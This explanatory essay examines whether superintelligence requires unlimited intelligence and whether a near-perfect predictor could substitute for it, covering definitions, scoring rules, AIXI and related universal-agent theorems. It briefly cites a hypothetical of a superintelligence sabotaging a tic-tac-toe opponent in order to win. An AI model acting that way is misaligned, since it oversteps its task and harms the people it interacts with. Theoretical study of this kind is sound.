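# Does superintelligence require unlimited intelligence, and could near-perfect prediction take its place?

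## What "unlimited", "optimal" and "predictor" mean in this question

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of any human. Researchers who write about artificial intelligence usually use the term in this sense, which is more modest than the unlimited mind people often picture, one that knows everything, calculates instantly and always gets its way. Does a system need unlimited intelligence to be a superintelligence? And could a system that only predicts take a superintelligence's place if its predictions were nearly perfect?

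### Definitions of superintelligence

The best-known early definition of superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. By this definition, the machine must be far more intelligent than the cleverest person, but Good's argument does not require the gap to be infinite or the explosion to continue forever.

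The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defined superintelligence by comparison with humans. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community don't meet this definition. They can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom also argued in the paper that physics limits computing, because a given volume and energy can hold only so much information. He evidently saw no conflict between this limit and his expectation of superintelligence.

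Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, grades performance separately for each kind of task. The grades run from subhuman (worse than most people) through par-human, weakly superhuman and strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) to optimal, where nothing could do better. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, at every cognitive task. The definition includes optimal performance to cover tasks at which people already do as well as anything could.

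Tic-tac-toe shows why the "or else" is needed. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* points out that a person can learn to play it perfectly with a little training, so perfect play is not superhuman, and a superintelligence could only draw against such a player. In arithmetic, by contrast, a computer could be billions of times faster than a person. The limit on performance also depends on what counts as part of the task. In a real game of tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence would have options beyond the moves on the board, and Arbital notes that if it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage its opponent.

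Researchers at Google DeepMind set the bar higher than Bostrom did. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguish three levels:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.
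- Universal AI is the theoretical limit: the best possible average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more.

To illustrate ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem, using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform the experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off, humans could in theory match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it.

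That standard is very demanding but still finite. Of the three levels, only Universal AI requires anything unlimited, since no computer can run it exactly. Genewein and colleagues place it beyond ASI, as an endpoint that increasingly powerful systems could approach. From here on, "superintelligence" will have a meaning drawn from these definitions together: a system that, across virtually all cognitive tasks, far outperforms people or plays optimally where nothing better is possible. By definition, then, superintelligence does not require unlimited intelligence.

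### The limits, and three senses of "unlimited"

Arbital and the DeepMind group (Genewein and colleagues) both say explicitly that a superintelligence would have limits. Arbital describes superintelligences as "still bounded" if physics is anything like what physicists now believe: presumably not infinitely smart or fast, not all-knowing, and unable to bring about every outcome that someone can describe. The entry warns against taking comfort from these limits, since a supernova's heat is also finite, yet a flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect someone who walked into one. Genewein and colleagues call ASI "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list constraints that fit fairly well under three different meanings of "unlimited".

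*Unlimited computation* would let a system carry out any calculation, however long, without using time or energy. This is physically impossible. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), and there are limits on how fast matter can compute (Bremermann's limit) and how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound). There are also mathematical limits. Some problems have no general solution. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For other problems, the work required appears to grow so fast with the problem's size that large cases become impractical. Genewein and colleagues caution that the bounds on these problems usually describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation.

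*Unlimited knowledge* is omniscience. Incomplete information and the finite precision of every measurement are obstacles to it. So is time, since a system that cannot simulate an economy or a living body precisely enough has to run the experiment and wait. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of aliens with millennia of extra science who try to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their figure would still be off, but a human could not say in advance whether it would be too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative standard epistemic efficiency.

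*A scale of ability with no top* is one where every level of performance has a better one above it. Ability at tic-tac-toe does have a top, because perfect play can't be improved on. Even the DeepMind group's very general scale has one, a mathematically defined agent called AIXI.

AIXI also shows how much the three senses differ. It has unlimited computation, but it starts out without knowledge of its surroundings, and its score is the highest possible on a scale that has a maximum.

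One constraint on the DeepMind list fits none of these headings. Moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are physically impossible however well anyone understands them. This would limit the power of even the most intelligent possible system.

The fundamental limits probably matter less in practice than the length of the list suggests. Genewein and colleagues write that these limits may leave "quite some slack" above the practical limits of real systems, and they concede that the list does not settle whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing.

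### Three kinds of best: the umbrella

Arbital describes "optimal" as the point where "God could do no better". That is clear enough for a board game in which both players see everything, but it is ambiguous when some facts are hidden, because God would presumably know them. "Optimal" could then mean the best choice given what the player knows, or the best choice given all the facts.

Someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it makes the day worth 8 in any weather. Going without makes the day worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. It rains on 30% of days.

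The standard way to compare such options is by *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and carrying it has an expected utility of 8. For someone who knows only the 30% figure, the best choice is to carry it every day.

Suppose the morning sky holds some evidence, and the best forecast anyone could extract from it gives a 10% chance of rain on 60% of days and a 60% chance on the other 40% (these average to 30%, as they must). Taking the umbrella is always worth 8. Going without is worth 9 on a 10% day, so it is better to leave the umbrella at home. On a 60% day, going without is worth only 4, so it is better to take it. The average value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6.

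A person who knew the future would leave the umbrella at home on the 70% of days that stay dry and carry it on the other 30%, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

The figure of 8.6 is *optimal given information*, meaning the highest expected result that the available evidence permits, ignoring the time and computation needed to think. Even an infinitely fast computer could not raise it, because the sky provides no more information. Omniscience would raise it to 9.4, and only new evidence can close any of that 0.8 gap. Even an omniscient agent would need the power to stop the rain to reach 10.

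So far the example has ignored the time and effort of thinking. Suppose that working out the forecast subtracts 0.7 a day. A program that does the work then nets 8.6 − 0.7 = 7.9, while a program that skips it and always carries the umbrella gets 8, so the second program is better. *Bounded optimality* means running the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment, with the time and effort of thinking counted. Which program is best depends on the machine. The forecast adds 0.6, so on hardware where working it out subtracts only 0.1, the best program does the work and nets 8.5.

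"Best" can therefore mean three numbers here: 8 for the bounded optimum on the slow machine, 8.6 for the optimum given the evidence, and 9.4 for omniscience. A superintelligence doesn't need to reach 9.4. Whether it needs to reach 8.6 depends on how well people do, because it must either clearly beat them or do as well as is possible.

### How to score a predictor

A *predictor* here is a system that only outputs probabilities for what will be observed. For example, it can give the chance of rain, but it doesn't decide whether to take an umbrella.

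To say that a predictor is nearly perfect, we need a way to grade it. The obvious method, rewarding it in proportion to the probability it gave to what actually happened, fails because it encourages exaggeration. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why. If a forecaster thinks something has an 80% chance, saying 100% earns an average reward of 0.8, while saying 80% earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (the supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the last term).

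Log loss fixes this problem. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and infinite if the forecaster called the event impossible. The forecaster who believes 80% now does best by saying 80%, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. Claiming 90% would raise the average to 0.79, and claiming 100% would carry a one-in-five chance of an infinite loss. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithmic one gives the same total whether the forecaster treats "blue or grey?" and "wet or dry?" as two questions or as one question with four answers.

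*Irreducible uncertainty* is the part of the log loss that no predictor with the same evidence could remove. Even a flawless forecaster with no information about the throw has an average log loss of 1 bit per toss of a fair coin. In the umbrella example, the best forecast loses 0.67 bits a day, and a bigger computer would not lower that figure for a forecaster looking at the same sky. A barometer might, because uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the evidence available.

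| What the chooser has | Average value of a day | Average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 30% figure | 8.0 | 0.88 |
| Best forecast from the sky, at no cost | 8.6 | 0.67 |
| The same forecast, at a cost of 0.7 | 7.9 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge of the day's weather | 9.4 | 0 |

*Calibration* is a weaker property that people easily mistake for accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated in this example, but the forecast is useless, and the forecaster never does better than 8.

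A *near-perfect predictor* is one whose log loss is almost as low as the evidence allows. It can still be wrong often. If the ideal forecaster in the umbrella example had to choose "rain" or "dry" each morning, it would say "dry" on the 10% days and "rain" on the 60% days. It would be right on 78% of days, and no forecaster with the same evidence could do better.

Falling slightly short of the ideal may not lead to worse decisions. Going without the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is below 20%, so a predictor that gave 12% and 57% instead of 10% and 60% would lead to the same choices and the same expected score of 8.6, although its log loss would be about 0.003 bits higher. Errors near the 20% threshold matter a little more because they can change the choice. Predicting 19% when the true chance is 21% lowers that day's expected score by 0.1. The same error would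 lower the score more if the stakes were higher, so whether a predictor is nearly perfect by log loss and whether it is good enough for this decision are separate judgements.

### Prediction and steering

In the umbrella example, the probabilities depended on the weather, while the values 8, 10 and 0 depended on the person's preferences. Someone who enjoys walking in the rain would have supplied different values. Yudkowsky and Soares base their account of intelligence on this distinction, dividing the work of intelligence into *prediction*, anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, choosing actions that lead to some outcomes over others. A system that steers is an *agent*.

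Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, meaning a table of how much each outcome is worth to it. The probabilities can be checked against what happens, but there is no similar test for the utility function. So two excellent predictors with the same information will tend towards the same forecasts, while two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards opposite outcomes.

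This makes a pure predictor look attractive, as a source of superhuman knowledge with no aims of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy one at a superhuman level. They argue that making good forecasts requires steering, and that even choosing which thought to think next involves a little of it. A physicist who wants to predict some new phenomenon, for example, has to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and get them.

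The definition of a near-perfect predictor weakens this argument, because such a predictor only has to be nearly as good as the *available* evidence allows, and it can do that without ever fetching a magnet. The point about choosing thoughts still holds, since a hard forecast may need a long and well-organised calculation. But steering one's own calculation towards a better forecast is quite different from steering the world. *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical essay on the book, accepts the division between predicting and steering but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It cites "strong hints" in recent AI development that prediction can improve a great deal without much growth in a system's desire to do anything else. Hints from a trend are weaker than an argument, though Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown how much steering good prediction needs either.

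### Two readings of the claim about prediction

The claim that a near-perfect predictor would be practically indistinguishable from a superintelligence does not come from a single text. It can mean two things, and one could be true even if the other is false.

The claim that a predictor could replace a superintelligence may mean that both would give the same answers to the same questions. For questions about what someone will observe, convergence makes this plausible, provided that both systems have the same evidence. But a superintelligent agent forecasting the weather could go and get a barometer, while a predictor has to use the observations it is given. Some requests, such as "design a bridge", don't ask for a forecast. A predictor can handle these only if someone rephrases them as forecasts, and the quality of the answer then depends on the rephrasing. Asking what a typical engineer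 would draw is likely to produce a typical engineer's design, however accurate the prediction.

It may instead be a claim about *results*, that whoever owned the predictor could achieve whatever a superintelligence could. This is true in the umbrella example. The owner hears "10%", compares 9 with 8 and leaves the umbrella at home, and no agent with the same evidence could do better. But the owner had to supply the values, list the options and compare them. That is easy with two options, but a plan made up of thirty yes-or-no decisions has about a billion possible versions, and asking the predictor about one per second would take 34 years.

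A program could automatically query the predictor for the probability that each possible plan leads to the outcome the owner wants, then select the plan with the highest probability. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* classes this kind of procedure as a form of consequentialism, the choice of actions by their expected consequences. Although the predictor still only outputs probabilities, the combination of predictor and search is an agent because it chooses actions to bring about a preferred outcome.

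## AIXI: the best possible agent with unlimited computing power

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Genewein and colleagues put it at the top of their scale. AIXI has unlimited computation but no initial knowledge of its surroundings, so it shows what an agent would gain from unlimited computation alone. Because its predictor is a separate part, we can also ask how much of its ability is prediction.

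### Building AIXI

AIXI starts from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method is based on a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, whose input is random bits from tosses of a fair coin. Most of the resulting programs do nothing interesting, but occasionally one prints a pattern such as 010101 and so on forever. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

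Each observation then updates the weights by Bayes's rule. Programs whose output doesn't match the observation drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. The probability of each possible next observation is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict it.

An agent also acts, so Hutter let each program read the agent's actions and return an observation and a reward after each one. A program is now a hypothesis about the environment, because it specifies what would follow any series of actions. AIXI looks ahead through every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

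$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and "arg max" picks the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible.
- $e_t$ is what the environment sends back, an observation together with a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.
- $m$ is the last step of the agent's life.
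- $U$ is the universal computer and $q$ is a program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that output exactly $e_1$ to $e_m$ when they read the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.

The maximisations and sums alternate because AIXI sees each observation before choosing the next action. Bayesian updating needs no separate step, since a program that contradicts the past contributes nothing to the last sum. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the same rule more compactly as $\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a)$. Here ξ (xi) is the weighted mixture of all environments, *h* is the history, and *Q** is the highest expected future reward any policy could get after taking action *a*.

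For example, suppose a machine has two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.6. The right button is either "dead" and always gives 0, or "generous" and always gives 1. Suppose also that only two programs fit what AIXI has seen so far, a "dead" program of 3 bits and a "generous" program of 4 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so AIXI assigns a probability of 2/3 to the dead program and 1/3 to the generous one.

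With one press left, the right button is worth 1/3 and the left button is worth 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses left, it tries the right button first. If the button is generous, AIXI keeps pressing it and collects 10. If it is dead, AIXI goes back to the left button and collects an average of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The expected total is 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 5.4 = 6.93, more than the 6 it would average by always pressing left. AIXI explores here, without any built-in curiosity, because its plan takes into account what it would learn.

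An omniscient agent would do better still, because it would press the right button only if that button was generous. Its average reward would be 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 6 = 7.33. AIXI averages 0.4 less because it has to find out which machine it has. It is optimal only relative to its prior and the information available to it.

### A score with a maximum

The scale that AIXI tops is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, a weighted average of an agent's performance across all computable environments:

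$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

The policy is π, each environment is ν, and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight, usually 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest program. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected reward in that environment, discounted so that later rewards count less than earlier ones, and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the score also lies between 0 and 1.

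Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* why no agent scores exactly 0 or 1. One simple program gives a reward of 1 forever whatever the agent does, and another gives 0 forever. Both have some weight in the score, so even the worst agent scores above 0 and even the best scores below 1. An agent's score is its expected reward in the mixture of all environments. AIXI maximises this quantity, so it has the highest score.

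So there is a maximum score even with unlimited computation. An agent that already acts as AIXI does would not score higher on a computer a million times faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, therefore treats an explosion in computing speed separately from an explosion in intelligence, and discusses whether intelligence has an upper bound.

Leike and Hutter also show that an ordinary, finite program can get as close to the maximum score as anyone likes. It needs a table listing what AIXI would do in every situation during the first *k* steps. Because later rewards are discounted, anything after those steps barely affects the score if *k* is large enough. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, a table covering 459 steps guarantees a score within 0.01 of AIXI's. But even if the environment can send back only one of two signals at each step, the table needs more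 than 10^138 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and filling it in requires knowing AIXI's choices. The result shows that a near-maximal score does not logically require an infinite machine, but it does not provide a practical way to achieve that score.

### The bound on prediction errors

The predictor inside AIXI has a remarkably strong guarantee. Suppose the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long. The mixture ξ contains that environment with a weight of 2^−K, so the probability it gives to any sequence of observations *x* is at least 2^−K times the probability μ(*x*) that the true environment gives:

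$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K}\mu(x), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 \xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu(x)+K$$

The left side of the second inequality is the predictor's total log loss, and the right side is the loss of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start, plus K bits. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the excess loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits over all time (about 693 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Solomonoff proved a related result, that the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to a finite total.

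For example, in a stream of yes-or-no observations, a forecast that misses the true probability by ten percentage points or more has an expected excess loss of at least 0.02 nats. On average, the predictor makes at most about 35,000 errors that large (693 / 0.02), even if the stream never ends.

The guarantee limits excess loss, not total loss. If the environment is an endless series of fair coin tosses, a short program describes it, and the predictor soon learns to assign heads a probability of 50%, but it still loses one bit per toss from then on.

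The bound is weaker for complicated worlds. An environment whose program must include a gigabyte of arbitrary facts has a K of at least about 8 billion bits, and the bound allows the predictor to make its mistakes late. The environment's probabilities also have to be computable, as Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states explicitly. In his 2012 paper, Hutter assumes that everything in nature meets this condition, but adds that his arguments seldom depend on this assumption.

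The bound has a more serious gap when the predictor belongs to an agent. It covers the observations that actually occur, but it doesn't limit how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the two-button machine might also contain a third program, in which pressing the right button gives a reward of 0 and permanently disables both buttons. This "fuse" program has a prior probability of 1/1,024. AIXI will still try the right button with ten presses left, because such a small risk hardly changes the expected reward of 6.93.

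If the fuse program is the true one, AIXI gets no further reward. Its predictor still meets its guarantee exactly. The total log loss is 10 bits, because 1/1,024 is 2^−10, and after the unexpected outcome the predictor forecasts every remaining zero correctly. AIXI made the best choice given its evidence, but the result was a disaster that no later learning could repair.

### How much can a falling apple teach?

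An ideal predictor could learn much faster than a person, but people dispute how much faster. The best-known claim is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in the 2008 essay "That Alien Message" that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. The pseudonymous blogger titotal disputed this in 2023, arguing that a few frames contain far too little information about gravity and that much simpler rules would fit them equally well.

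Some arithmetic supports titotal's view of what can be learned from the fall. Three frames give three positions, which is enough to estimate one constant acceleration. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger closer to the Earth, but over a fall of one metre it changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million. That would shift the apple by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Relativistic corrections at the Earth's surface are smaller still, around one part in a billion. So the frames can't distinguish constant gravity from Newton's law, or Newton's law from general relativity.

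A Solomonoff predictor considers every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so considering any particular one is not much of an achievement. If a program based on general relativity needs 200 more bits than one based on constant acceleration, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60. Both programs predict the same pixels, so the factor is the same after the third frame.

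This calculation isn't conclusive, because an image contains more than the position of an apple. Light, shadows, and the shapes of leaves and grass all carry information about physics, and people surely do not extract all of it. Yudkowsky's broader point, that human scientists use their evidence far less efficiently than an ideal reasoner would, still holds even though his example fails. But if two theories predict the same observations, more thought about those observations will not show which one is true, so a superintelligence would have to make different observations, as physicists did.

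### Objections and replies

AIXI is incomputable, so no computer could implement it exactly, however long it ran. To add up the weights in the formula, a computer would have to know which programs will ever produce the right output, which is undecidable, like the halting problem. AIXI is usually defended as a standard for practical systems to approximate. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares it to perfect minimax play in games, which programs approximate with shortcuts. This defense is reasonable but limited, because a standard that leaves out the time and computation an agent needs can't be used to decide which shortcuts are worth taking.

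Another objection is that AIXI exchanges actions and observations with its environment but has no location inside it. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the agent "Cartesian" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Any real approximation would be a physical object that its surroundings could damage and that would affect them too, for example by giving off heat. AIXI also can't have an accurate hypothesis about its own workings, because all its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable. Leike and Hutter mention that a program may stop producing observations, which can be interpreted as the agent's death, but this still doesn't give AIXI a model of the machine it runs on.

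*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the part of this objection about self-knowledge. Its agents form hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as its environment, so they predict their own actions along with their observations. This works only if the hypotheses include the true one, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is hard to ensure when two such agents interact, because each has to predict an agent that is predicting it.

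A *reflective oracle* solves the problem. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The oracle lets the agents predict one another consistently. An agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so two identical copies can cooperate in situations where they would betray each other under standard game theory.

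The construction shows that an ideal predictor can include itself in what it predicts without paradox. However, it relies on an oracle that no physical computer could provide, so it does not answer the objection about incomputability. It also deals more directly with how an agent can predict its own behaviour than with how it can protect its own hardware.

Leike and Hutter raise a more fundamental objection, disputing the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI weights each hypothesis by the length of its program, and that length depends on the choice of universal computer. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because translating programs from one universal computer to another adds a fixed number of bits, which shifts the bound on prediction errors by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such result holds for AIXI's actions.

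Their main construction, a "dogmatic prior", can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish. It relies on a universal computer chosen to give a high weight to an environment in which any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects a little reward from doing so, and will therefore never find out that the penalty isn't real.

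The two-button machine shows why. If the prior probabilities are 1/2 for the fuse program (instead of 1/1,024), 1/3 for the dead program and 1/6 for the generous one, then with ten presses remaining, trying the right button is worth only 1/6 × 10 + 1/3 × 5.4 = 3.47, against 6 for staying with the left. Staying with the left is better however many presses remain. All three programs predict that the left button gives a reward of 0.6, so pressing it provides no evidence about which program is true, and AIXI keeps pressing it forever even if the right button is generous.

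Leike and Hutter derive several uncomfortable results from this construction. With an unlucky choice of universal computer, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a version of the Legg-Hutter measure that uses a different one. With a suitable choice of universal computer for the measure, almost any policy can score close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. AIXI was also once claimed to be "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, so it does not set AIXI apart.

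Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal computer, which weakens the reply that dogmatic ones are contrived and that AIXI would behave sensibly with a natural one. Requiring a short translator from an ordinary universal computer would not be enough. A dogmatic computer needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs if its prior makes AIXI obey whenever AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. Also requiring a short translator in the other direction would rule out more cases, but the same problem would arise in choosing the ordinary computer.

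Another reply is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. This overcomes bad priors, but the agent will sometimes take steps it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that agents with the strongest guarantees of this kind are certain to die.

None of this counts against superintelligence, since I. J. Good's machine only had to surpass people. It does undermine the idea of a single best possible agent, because "optimal given information" has a definite meaning only after someone has fixed the starting probabilities, as in the umbrella example.

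The dogmatic prior also shows a weakness in using a predictor as a substitute for an agent. While AIXI presses the left button, it predicts the results perfectly, with zero log loss, but it is completely wrong about what the right button would do. Leike and Hutter describe this as a general feature of AIXI, which learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but not necessarily of those it avoids. A near-perfect record on what has happened therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what other actions would do, which anyone choosing between plans needs.

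### How much of AIXI is prediction?

All of AIXI's knowledge of the world is in its predictor. The rest of the agent adds up rewards and searches through possible futures. This search is simple to describe but enormous. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking 50 steps ahead means examining 4^50, or about 10^30, branches. AIXI can do this because it has unlimited computing power, but for a real system, planning could easily be harder than prediction.

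Catt and colleagues asked whether more prediction could replace the search. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then acting as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and adds that choice to the record it uses to predict itself. Each choice is at least as good as the self-prediction it was based on, so the predictions gradually improve too.

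The two-button machine, without the fuse program, shows how self-prediction can replace a plan. If Self-AIXI expects to press buttons at random after this turn, whatever it learns, then trying the right button is worth only its immediate 1/3, so it presses left. If it expects to stay with a generous button and abandon a dead one, trying the right button is worth 6.93. Pressing left now and trying the right button next time is worth 6.8, so Self-AIXI tries the right button at once. It looks only one action ahead, because its expectations about itself already contain the rest of the plan. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

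Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance, judged by the mixture of environments, converges to AIXI's. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall from the best achievable reward doesn't grow too much when it tries an action it would not normally take. They conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition. In experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting version beat a planning version in three environments and matched it in two.

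Kim and Lee removed the unproven condition by having Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time. They also built AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. AIQI predicts only how much total reward it will collect over a set period if it takes a given action. It inserts past reward totals into the record of its history, spaced widely enough that each total is already known. A Solomonoff-style predictor then continues the pattern. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted total, except when it occasionally explores at random.

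Given the right settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best performance possible from the situation it is in. AIXI has no such guarantee, because an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter rules it out for any agent that, like AIXI, never acts at random, when the margin is below a quarter of the reward scale. Kim and Lee's proof assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. That pattern depends on the agent's predictions, and Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to resolve this circularity.

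The guarantee covers only how well the agent eventually acts "from wherever it finds itself," and the agent may have got there by ruining a better situation. For example, if the two-button machine contains the fuse program, an agent that keeps acting at random will sooner or later press the right button and disable everything. Every policy earns zero from then on, so the agent is performing as well as possible.

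AIQI also learns poorly from other people's experience. From a record of somebody else's actions, it learns how much reward follows when that person's policy continues to choose the actions, which may be a bad guide to what AIQI could achieve. AIXI can use such a record to learn how the environment works and then plan its own actions. If any policy can learn to act optimally from the record, AIXI can too. An agent can therefore replace a model of the world with predictions of its own rewards only when it gathers its own experience.

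Self-AIXI and AIQI replace almost all of the planning with prediction. They are still agents because each picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

### Must a capable agent contain a predictor?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the opposite direction. Anyone who can query an agent that is good at reaching goals can extract a predictive model of its environment from its choices.

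The method works like a series of bets, in which the agent's choices reveal a probability it never states. Suppose we want to know the chance that pulling a certain lever opens a door. We let the agent choose between two goals. It can turn left first, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most 20 times, or it can turn right first, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than 20 times. A competent agent picks the turn that goes with the more likely outcome. We then repeat the choice with thresholds of 21, 22 and so on. If the agent switches from right to left at around 30, the chance must be roughly 30%.

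The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its probabilities do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts different goals and never acts at random.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* successive subgoals, with *n* greater than 1, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

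If the true probability of some transition is *P*, the extracted estimate is then off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a probability of 50% and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when *n* is 101, and 0.7 points when *n* is 10,001. An agent that performs this well on longer goals must have a more accurate model. For very rare events, though, the error can be large compared with the probability itself, and an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about them.

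The competence assumption is demanding because it must hold for the agent's worst goal as well as on average. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that randomize their actions if δ is below one half. The extension also needs far fewer kinds of goal.

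The result doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Agents need a predictive model because they have to combine several steps.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, while Kim and Lee say that optimal behaviour does not require an explicit world model. Part of the difference comes from the term "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous, noting that even a policy can implicitly contain one. The two theorems also concern different tasks. AIQI pursues a single reward, whereas the agents of Richens and colleagues must succeed at whatever goal someone gives them, and this range of goals exposes the transition probabilities. A superintelligence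 has to do well at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is much more like the agents of Richens and colleagues than like AIQI.

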